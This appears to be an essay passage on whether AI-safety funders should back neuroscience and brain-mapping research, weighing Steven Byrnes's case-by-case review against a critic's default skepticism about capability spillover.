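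Byrnes agrees that funders should be skeptical by default and treat faster AI as a serious harm, but he thinks they still have to assess each argument. He compares the critic to people who ignore every warning of catastrophe because earlier prophecies failed. The critic replies that ignoring such warnings is fairly reasonable, and that anyone with a real warning has to argue well enough to overcome the doubt.

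The disagreement depends partly on how many of the proposals that promise low spillover would deliver it. Suppose 20 out of 100 would. A reviewer who approves 80% of these good proposals and 30% of the bad ones would fund 16 good projects and 24 bad ones. If 50 out of 100 were good, the same reviewer would fund 40 good projects and 15 bad ones. Case-by-case review can therefore do more harm than good when most proposals are bad, even if the reviewer is fairly skilled.

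Byrnes thinks many past mistakes happened because researchers published findings that alignment required without noticing that AI developers would need them too. Somebody would have made these findings before AGI anyway, so publishing early only brought AGI closer. He suggests asking whether developers could build AGI without the finding. Research on how the brain decides what to reward passes this test, but research on how rewards change the cortex does not. A funder can apply the test without trusting the applicant's intentions.

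Another of Byrnes's observations supports the critic. He thinks many researchers who work on dangerous new kinds of AI sincerely believe they are making AI safer. He describes one who went from university research on AI capabilities to a safety training program, then back to similar research at a nonprofit that presents itself as focused on safety. If experts can be this wrong about their own work, funders who rely on their descriptions will often be wrong too.

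Funders can check more about a mapping project than about most research. Before paying, a funder can specify the brain region, the molecular labels and who will receive the data. It can also fund a pilot sample before deciding whether to fund a map of the whole brain. These conditions would make it much harder for a project that began with the hypothalamus to shift to studying how the cortex learns, though they wouldn't show what future AI might extract from a map.
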